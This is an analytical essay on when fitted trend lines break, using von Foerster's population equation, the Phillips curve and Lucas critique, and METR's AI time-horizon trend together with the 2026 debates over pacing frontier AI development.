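The Malthusian step failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) found that world output from the year 1 to 1973 followed a steeper curve than population, close to a constant divided by the *square* of the years remaining. Output per person must therefore have been rising instead of staying at subsistence, so the future of the population depended on how many children richer people would have.

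Demographers call the change from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve, and birth rates usually follow some decades later. Suppose a country has 40 births and 38 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, and so grows by 0.2% a year. If deaths fall to 15, growth rises to 2.5%. If births then fall to 15 too, growth stops. Worldwide, the gap between birth and death rates was widest in the 1960s. Late in that decade there were about 34 births and 13 deaths a year per 1,000 people, compared with about 16 births and 8 deaths now.

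Rising income lowers births in several ways. Parents need fewer births when most children survive. Where good jobs require schooling, each child costs more and starts earning later, and a mother who leaves paid work gives up a higher wage. But income does not explain every fall in births. In China, births fell from nearly six per woman to under three during the 1970s, while the country was still poor and the government was pressing couples to have smaller families.

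In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population growth rises with income while people are poor and falls once they are rich, so the model produces both the acceleration and the slowdown. Kremer published it about 25 years after growth had peaked, so it explains the break but does not test whether anyone could have forecast it.

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is a little unfair to the paper, which ends by discussing smaller families. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. It described this as extraordinarily difficult and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*,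 recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, whose aim was to get people to limit population growth before the planet's limits did. The birth rate has since halved, without such penalties in most countries. The paper treated births as something a government might control and did not explain how they would change on their own.

The curve and the causal account failed together, for the same reason. More people may well produce better technology, as the coalition argument held. But a singularity also requires better technology to keep producing more people, and the evidence for that link came from centuries when nearly everyone was poor. In Woodward's terms, the relation was not invariant under a large rise in income. A forecaster who asked only whether the trend had a plausible cause would have been reassured. It would have helped more to ask what happens to births when incomes double,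 because the equation has no term for income.

### What people knew in 1960

Biology alone limited how long the equation could hold. Even in the fastest-growing countries, births have rarely exceeded deaths by more than about 4% of the population a year, and the equation requires a higher rate than that for the whole world from 2002 onwards. The trend therefore had to break by around 2002, but it actually broke more than thirty years earlier.

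By 1960, demographers knew that birth rates tended to fall after death rates did. Warren Thompson had described this pattern in 1929, and Frank Notestein had developed it into a general theory by 1945. Birth rates had already fallen in western Europe and North America, and Japan's had halved in the ten years after 1947. In 1958, United Nations demographers assumed that birth rates in poorer countries would eventually fall too, and projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000. That projection was about 2% too high, compared with 12% for the equation.

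The demographers' earlier record was much worse. In 1951 the United Nations projected between 3.0 and 3.6 billion people for 1980. The equation gives 4.0 billion, closer to the actual 4.4 billion. The demographers had the right mechanism but underestimated how fast death rates would fall, so the equation was more accurate for the next two decades even though it left out the mechanism.

The theory of the transition did not supply a date either. In 1960 birth rates were still high across most of Asia, Africa and Latin America. In the United States they had risen after the war, which the theory had not predicted. A well-informed demographer could have said that population would probably stop following the hyperbola because families would get smaller, but could not have known that growth would peak within the decade.

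Someone could also have expected a slowdown without any theory of births. In 1960, the ecologist Edward Deevey identified two earlier surges in human numbers, one after people developed tools and one after they took up farming. According to NCPA, an American free-market policy group, Deevey noted that both had ended in a plateau and expected the third to end the same way. This was an outside view in the original sense, though it rested on only two cases.

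Forecasts of when the population will peak still differ according to whether they model births. Yakovenko added a term to the hyperbola that turns the singularity into a peak, and forecast a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The United Nations estimate for late 2026 is already higher than that, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. United Nations demographers, who project births and deaths by age, said in 2024 that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Their projections of births may be too high. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) covers an analysis suggesting that women worldwide are probably already having too few children to replace their generation. If so, the population would still grow for some decades, because so many people alive now are young.

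## The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

The Phillips curve is the relation in which wages or prices rise faster when unemployment is low. It held in British data for about a century, then broke down in the late 1960s and 1970s. Two economists had predicted the failure by asking what the relation depended on. Robert Lucas later generalized their reasoning into the Lucas critique, which holds that a relation fitted under one policy may not hold under another. A regime change is a change in policy, behaviour or inputs that alters the relation a line was fitted to. AI's trend lines may have gone through more than one since June 2026.

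### A century of British wages

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared unemployment with wage growth in the United Kingdom from 1861 to 1957. He fitted his curve only to the years up to 1913, and Humphrey (1986) notes that the figures for 1948–1957 also lay close to it. The curve therefore passed an out-of-sample test across a gap of 35 years. With U as the percentage of workers unemployed, it was

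wage growth (% a year) = −0.9 + 9.64 × U^(−1.39)

On the Phillips curve, wages stay flat when unemployment is 5.5% and rise by about 1.8% a year when it is 2.5%. That rise roughly matched productivity growth at the time, so prices should be stable. Phillips's explanation, as Econlib summarises it, was that when few people are out of work, firms have to raise wages faster to attract the workers they need.

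In 1960 the economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow looked for a similar relation in the United States. The points on their first plot were widely scattered, and the relation seemed to have shifted upwards in the 1940s and 1950s. They still drew a rough curve and described it as a "menu of choice" for policymakers. The country could have stable prices with about 5.5% unemployment, or 3% unemployment with prices rising by about 4.5% a year.

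Samuelson and Solow said that the trade-off they described covered only the next few years and that policy might shift it, so later accounts are unfair when they blame them, as they often do, for promising a permanent one. They thought a period of weak demand could move the curve down by lowering people's expectations of inflation, or up by leaving more workers permanently unemployable. They had no evidence to decide between the two.

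### What Friedman and Phelps predicted

Phelps (1967) argued in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time* that the curve moves up one-for-one with expected inflation. If everyone expects prices to rise by 4%, wages have to rise by an extra 4% to keep up. Only one unemployment rate is then compatible with steady inflation. If a government holds unemployment below that rate, inflation exceeds expectations, people raise their expectations, and the curve moves up again.

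Milton Friedman made the same argument in *The Role of Monetary Policy* (1968) and called the sustainable level the natural rate of unemployment. Employers and workers at first mistake general inflation for a change in their own prices and wages, so firms hire more. Once workers notice that everything they buy costs more, they demand higher wages and the extra jobs disappear. Friedman guessed that the first stage would last two to five years, but stressed that this was a personal judgment.

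Friedman and Phelps could also explain why the curve had looked stable. Friedman wrote that Phillips had implicitly described a world in which everyone expected stable prices. The curve should fit well in such a period, and it should sit higher when or where average inflation was higher. Phelps thought that the existing studies had averaged several curves whose expected inflation rates differed only slightly. For most of 1861–1913, the gold standard kept Britain's long-run inflation near zero, so those five decades of data tested the curve under only one kind of policy and were weaker evidence than their length suggested.

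The official US figures for the following years show what happened.

| Year | Unemployment | Consumer price inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 1971 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| 1975 | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 1979 | 5.8% | 11.3% |

From 1963 to 1969, unemployment fell and inflation rose, as the Phillips curve implies. But unemployment was almost the same in 1963, 1971 and 1979, while inflation was very different. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022) plots the two periods side by side and says that Friedman and Phelps were essentially alone in predicting the breakdown. The institute is a free-market think tank sympathetic to Friedman, but Cochrane (2018), in *Friedman 1968 at 50*, also treats the argument about the Phillips curve as Friedman's most lasting contribution.

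Oil prices jumped in 1973 and again in 1979, which would have raised inflation and unemployment under almost any theory, so the 1970s as a whole are an imperfect test. The figure for 1971 is better evidence, because inflation was already three points higher than in 1963 at about the same unemployment, two years before the first oil shock.

A forecaster using the Lindy calculation in 1957 would have given a 97-year-old relation only a 13% chance of ending within fifteen years. Friedman and Phelps did better because they had identified a variable, expected inflation, that had barely moved while economists were collecting the data. Von Foerster's population equation had omitted income in much the same way, but Friedman and Phelps pointed out the Phillips curve's omission before the relation broke.

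### When the fitted numbers depend on the policy

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), generalised the argument. An economist's model has the form

y = F(x, θ)

where y is the outcome, x is what the government does, and θ stands for the numbers that the economist estimates from past data. To judge a new policy, the economist keeps θ fixed and puts in new values of x. Lucas objected that θ describes people's decisions, and that sensible people decide partly on the basis of what they expect the government to do. If λ is the rule by which the government sets policy, the correct model is

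y = F(x, θ(λ))

With data from the old rule, we can estimate only θ(λ_old). More data from the same years make that estimate more precise but no closer to θ(λ_new). In the terms Woodward uses for explanations, the fitted relation is not invariant under a change of policy rule.

Suppose that

unemployment = 6 − (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. The central bank aims for 2% inflation and misses a little in either direction, and people expect 2%. The data then fall exactly on the line

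unemployment = 8 − inflation

An economist who fits this line will conclude that 5% inflation would lower unemployment to 3%. When the central bank tries it, unemployment does fall to 3% in the first year. Then people come to expect 5% inflation, and unemployment returns to 6% while inflation stays at 5%. If people always expect last year's inflation to continue, keeping unemployment at 3% would require inflation of 5%, then 8%, then 11%. Here λ is the inflation target, and θ, the constant in the fitted line, equals 6 + λ. Raising the target from 2% to 5% therefore raises θ from 8 to 11.

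The slope can change too. In Lucas's own model of the Phillips curve, sellers see only the price of their own product and have to guess how much of a rise is general inflation. They increase output in proportion to the share of price variation that is particular to their market:

share = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ measures how much individual prices vary around the average and σ how unpredictable the average is. With τ = 2 and σ = 1 the share is 80%. If erratic policy raises σ to 4, it falls to 20%, so the same inflation surprise increases output only a quarter as much. A government that keeps trying to surprise people weakens the relation it is relying on.

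Lucas also analyzed a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms would think it permanent. If firms expect the credit to come and go often, they have a reason to buy while it lasts. Using plausible interest and depreciation rates, Lucas found that introducing such a credit would increase the amount of machinery firms want by about seven times as much as if they thought it permanent.

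### How often the critique matters in practice

In a 1995 paper subtitled "Theory without Measurement", Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the literature that cites Lucas. They found very few cases where anyone had shown that the critique mattered in real data. Most writers cited it as a reason to avoid a method, without checking whether the problem was present. One can check by finding a time when the policy rule changed and testing whether the fitted relation changed too. Several published relations had stayed constant through such changes.

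This is a fair reply to anyone who uses the critique to dismiss every fitted relation, although the usual test can miss the problem. In 2001 Jesper Lindé simulated economies in which the critique held by construction, and found that the test often missed it with as much data as economists normally have. Policy changes may also have been too small, or too slow to affect expectations, for the effect to show. A forecaster should probably treat the critique as a reason to look for a regime change, but still ask for evidence that the change is large enough to matter.

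Lucas did not object to short-term forecasting. He wrote that his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for this purpose, and he credited forecasters with real success, which they achieved partly by ignoring their own theory. They refitted their equations often, made little use of data from before 1947, and lowered their next forecast by the average error if recent ones had been too high.

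The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry later worked out why such habits work. After a structural break, a simple forecast that adapts to the latest data can beat a causal model that is only slightly wrong. Suppose a quantity closes half the gap to its normal level every year, and a policy change raises that level from 10 to 14. One forecaster knows this mechanism but still believes the normal level is 10. Another is unaware of the mechanism and simply predicts last year's value again.

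| Year after the change | Actual | Causal forecast | Its error | Last year's value | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 2 | 13 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 13.75 | 11.75 | 2 | 13.5 | 0.25 |

The causal forecaster is right about everything except one number, so its forecasts are off by 2 every year until someone corrects that number. Neither forecaster predicted the break. Only the causal forecaster could have predicted the break's effect, and that would have required knowing that the policy was about to change and how far the change would move the normal level.

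Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts, which start from the latest cost, adapt in a similar way. This suits someone who wants to know next year's value and is willing to refit. But adapting quickly means estimating the slope from little data. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a forecaster who uses only the last two yearly changes instead of the last seven will have a typical error about 40% larger at a horizon of five years. That larger error is worth accepting if the trend really did change two years ago, but otherwise the forecaster has discarded useful data.

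### The regime behind the AI lines

AI trend lines come from a period when companies, governments and investors behaved fairly consistently, and some of that behaviour changed in 2026.

Companies mostly decided for themselves when to release a model until June 2026, when the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Many AI trend lines date each model by its public release. With METR's seven-month doubling time, a twenty-day delay puts a model about 6% below the line, too little to notice among the scatter. A six-month delay would put it about 45% below. Progress would then appear to slow even if developers were advancing as fast as ever. So forecasters now have to say whether they are predicting what companies have built or what the public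 can use.

Companies also raced each other. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. By that night, according to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Agreeing in public is easy, so this alone is weak evidence that the pace would change.

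Investors kept supplying more money as models improved. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that this money is the main short-run force behind AI progress and depends on momentum. If a pause broke the momentum, investors might not come back, and progress would then depend only on the slower improvement of chips. This is Lucas's kind of argument, because the pause would do its damage by changing what investors expect. The post offers little evidence for it, and the first market reaction to a small delay was positive. Citing Reuters, Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the company announced the delay, having fallen below their initial offering price the week before. A single morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a long pause or a year of disappointing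 results.

AI systems that speed up AI research would be a further regime change, and a later section deals with them.

### The training delay of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

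The AI Futures Project used its causal model to estimate the effect of a six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of its length, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research and development continues, including most of the work that leads to later models. Someone with only a trend line might have moved the whole line six weeks to the right.

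The essay also described a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable. Anthropic will try 14 days, and Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

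| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
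| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

A single delay of 42 days has far less effect than a 14-day wait that a company repeats for every model. As with Lucas's tax credit, the effect depends on whether the measure is a one-off or a lasting rule. Even the repeated wait has a fairly mild effect because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra "year or two" hoped for in the September essay.

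The model that produced these figures could be wrong for the reason Lucas gave. Anthropic's slowdown might delay progress by more than three days if rivals respond by slowing down too, or by less if they see a chance to overtake. Nobody has data on how AI companies behave after one of them voluntarily slows down.

The delay hardly matters for a forecast of next year's models. Even if it held back the whole field by six weeks, the next point on METR's line would be only about 13% too low, and if the AI Futures Project is right, the shortfall is under 1%. The effect of a 90-day waiting period is harder to forecast because it depends on how companies respond. Lucas thought economists could hope to predict how people respond to a rule that everyone understands in advance, but not to a series of unannounced decisions. By that standard, forecasters have a better chance of predicting how companies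 respond to a waiting period fixed in law than to sudden withdrawals like the one in June.

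## The time-horizon line for AI agents

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In March 2025 METR reported that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth since then has stayed roughly exponential but has been much faster than that rate. Analysts meanwhile argued over whether the trend was about to flatten.

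### How METR builds the line

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the tasks, giving them broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable timing, so METR used a value supplied by an expert for those. The tasks take a person up to about 30 hours.

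Each model then attempts each task several times, and software scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results of each model. The formula that METR gives for this curve can be rearranged as

odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.86. On 12-minute tasks its odds are 5^0.86, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% success rate. On five-hour tasks it succeeds 20% of the time. This slope is realistic for early 2025, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

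METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line, but it also doesn't explain why they fall on one. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical puzzles, describes the logistic curve as a convenient form and says that the method offers no causal interpretation.

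An agent's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 can do any job that takes a person two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, and someone who already knew the project would usually be faster.

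### Scoring the original line

When METR published the line, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR said that growth might have sped up in 2024, but in a check on part of the data, the 2023–2025 growth rate was within 11% of the rate since 2019. Seven months was therefore a reasonable doubling time to use. The table starts with a one-hour horizon in March 2025 and extends it using that doubling time and two shorter ones.

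| Doubling time | February 2026 | November 2026 | Growth over the 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.0 hours | 7.2 hours | 7-fold |
| 4 months | 6.7 hours | 32 hours | 32-fold |
| 3.6 months | 8.3 hours | 47 hours | 47-fold |

In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, four times what the original line predicted for that month. The line does not reach 12 hours until April 2027. The estimate's 95% confidence interval is 5.3 to 66 hours, which rules out the seven-month forecast but not the four-month one. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The original line predicted a horizon of only about seven hours even by November.

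The original line was thus two doublings too low after 11 months. If shocks are typical of fast-improving technologies, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of about 1.4 doublings for a one-year forecast from a six-year record. The error was therefore large, but it would have only mildly surprised a forecaster who had put honest error bars on the line.

Estimates of the doubling time have kept falling. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Version 1.1 of METR's measure, released in January 2026 with more long tasks, gave a little over four months. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), gives about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

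These figures cover different years, which accounts for some of the change. For version 1.1, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models and left out early ones such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. A line fitted to the new data alone therefore starts near the point where growth sped up. Choosing between the long record and the recent one means choosing a starting date, which also changed the answer a lot in the Lindy calculation.

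The slope holds up well against errors in the human timings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed task lengths, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons are much less certain. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line without changing its slope. But if METR's best human testers tended to take the hardest tasks, the slope could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

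### Cotra's forecast and its correction

In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. The longest measured at that point was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. Recent growth might have been faster, so Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

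Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours within weeks. By early March, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed their horizon would be over 100 hours.

Cotra used the trend line sensibly but gave the older slope too much weight. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, the time horizon would grow from five hours in late November 2025 to about 48 hours at the end of 2026, which is above Cotra's 80th percentile. Cotra's revised guess roughly continues the fastest slope, since growing from 12 hours to 100 in eleven months requires a doubling time of 3.6 months.

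The revised guess may be impossible to score. METR (2026) reported in February that the version 1.1 tasks were already nearly saturated, meaning the best models solved most of them. Cotra counted only 19 tasks that took people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. A few more successes or failures would have moved the estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon a lot.

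Cotra also doubts that the measure stays meaningful for such long tasks. METR wants tasks that nobody can split into independent pieces, so it counts a thousand one-hour problems as one-hour tasks. But people can usually divide a project that takes years into pieces that take weeks. If agents could do the same, an agent that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a project is itself hard and people benefit from understanding the whole. Still, this possibility is a specific reason why doublings might get easier, as the AI Futures Project's model assumes. METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, but warns that there is little data on how fast doublings would get easier.

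### The sigmoid that had already passed its steepest point

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues published an S-shaped curve for AI agents' time horizons, with its steepest point on 6 June 2025. A curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point. GPT-5 came out two months after that date with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the curve passed close to that value. The curve's ceiling therefore cannot have been much above four and a half hours.

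The curve was already in doubt when it was published. Its data ended with a model from November 2025. METR had since published an estimate of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to the AXRP podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Opus 4.6 then scored more than twice the curve's likely ceiling.

Their second model, which multiplies a sigmoid for base models by one for reasoning, was not accurate for much longer than the first. It predicted that reasoning would improve fastest in June 2026, and its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month line until about July, then flattened. Opus 4.6 had already exceeded both forecasts in February. Both sigmoids in the second model are functions of the release date. Although the model names two technologies and so looks more causal than a line, it contains no information about what developers did to improve reasoning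 or how long they could continue.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, but they still called continued exponential growth plausible. They were partly right about fragility, because the seven-month line did fail, though in the other direction. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the same stated aim. It adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

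METR had declined to fit a logistic trend because early data barely constrain the ceiling, as Wagenvoort's simulations showed. This is a good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is far away.

### Four curves with the same past

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refits the version 1.1 results with four curves for how ability grows over time. A straight line means exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic means growth speeds up, a power law can do either, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The table gives the average dates when each curve reaches 50% horizons of a month and of 125 years.

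| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The post also fitted a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date, like the 1960 population equation. Fitting it to the data barely changed the date assumed beforehand, so the data contained almost no information about that date.

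A commenter from METR replied that the record goes back to 2019 and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full record best. The author then added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well, though no smooth curve fitted the 2024 bend well. The analyst therefore has to choose between the three rising curves on grounds other than fit, which is Goodman's problem in practice. The choice matters fairly little over the next year, but it moves the predicted date of a 125-year horizon by more than two years.

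### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves out of sample. The curves mean the following when applied to the logarithm of METR's horizon.

| Curve | What it implies for the time horizon |
|---|---|
| One straight line | A constant doubling time |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Two doubling times, with a possible jump between the lines |
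| A line with at most one break | The doubling time may change once, on a date the data choose |
| A line with a logarithmic term | Doublings get faster, but only slowly |
| Quadratic | The growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Doublings get faster, at a rate the data choose |
| Exponential | The logarithm of the horizon itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | The horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date |

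The researchers used expanding-window validation. For METR's horizon, they fitted each curve to the data available in January 2024 and scored its predictions against all later models. Then they added the next data point, refitted every curve, and repeated the process to the end of the record. They chose in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the six months after each cutoff. To see whether a ranking depended on a single model, they dropped observations one at a time. Any curve that overtook the leader in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best.

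Epoch ran this test on four measures of AI progress: METR's time horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, progress had clearly sped up, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

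A single straight line best described the trend on WeirdML. This benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on that setting. But its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test might have missed a real change in the trend.

### Does the word "reasoning" name a cause?

Labeling models as reasoning or non-reasoning adds information that release dates don't, because developers released both kinds during the same period. For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and Anthropic released a new non-reasoning version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October. Fitting a separate line to each kind can capture differences between them that a single line with a break at a given date cannot.

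Epoch warns, however, that the division is not clean. Within a few months, developers began letting models use more computing power when answering, relying more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards for success), and having models write out their reasoning first. The label covers all three changes, so we cannot tell from it what would happen if one of them stopped. In Woodward's terms, nobody has established which of these relations would hold under an intervention.

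The forecast depends on why growth sped up. If it sped up because developers were moving a rising share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, it should slow again, since that share cannot exceed 100%. Moore's argument about the unused area on a chip had the same form. If reasoning is a better method with plenty of room for improvement, the faster growth could last much longer. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown so far. A third possibility is that AI is speeding up its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, which a later section examines.

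The reasoning-model label also benefited from hindsight. Epoch picked its eight curves in 2026, when the bend was already visible and reasoning models were known to have appeared around the same time. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the second line, and one in late 2024 would have had too few reasoning models to estimate its slope.

Some people had a causal argument for faster progress before most of it happened. Greenblatt recalls finding fairly compelling arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning could bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. The best model that month had a horizon of a little over two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. The argument was right that progress would speed up, but Opus 4.6 didn't pass eight hours until six months later. The original trend line would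 have put eight hours in December 2026.

I would call the label partial causal knowledge.

It identifies which models belong to the new regime. That was enough to improve six-month forecasts, but it doesn't show what would end the regime.

### What the tasks measure

A steady line is less useful if it tracks only the skills that developers train for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the tasks in the range that mattered most at the time were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, and that OpenAI had openly targeted these skills. Only 14 tasks fell in that range, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon noticeably. The post warns that progress on other skills may be slower because developers have ordinary commercial reasons to train on work like this. It doesn't accuse them of training to improve their place on METR's chart.

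METR checked for a narrower problem, that models might do better on the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. For most models, removing these tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Even the lower figure is more than twice the seven-month line's prediction for that month, so the faster growth does not depend on the public tasks.

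Nguyen and Fithian asked whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI models and estimated this relation from the data instead. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's did, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

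They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to human time, the points almost matched METR's original chart. But they warn that the relation between human time and difficulty may change as tasks get longer. The November update added much longer tasks, so a doubling from 20 hours to 40 may not represent the same gain as one from two hours to four.

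For the update, METR also tested models on work that software cannot easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which fits Epoch's finding that the measures that showed clear acceleration were mostly in programming and mathematics.

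### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the METR line with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own research work. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from ECI scores. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier on 1 September 2026, Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

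Naam's addendum responds to three objections. One is that the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison, since the long horizons were converted from another index rather than measured by METR. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data.

The remaining objection concerns impossible tasks. Suppose 15% of the requests inside a company cannot succeed, perhaps because they are unclear or the idea is wrong. A model must then succeed on 94% of the rest, which means odds of 16 to 1, to reach 80% overall. With the slope used earlier, its 80% horizon becomes 25 times shorter than its 50% horizon, instead of five times shorter. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of the gap, although people who want to delegate real work have to deal with them too.

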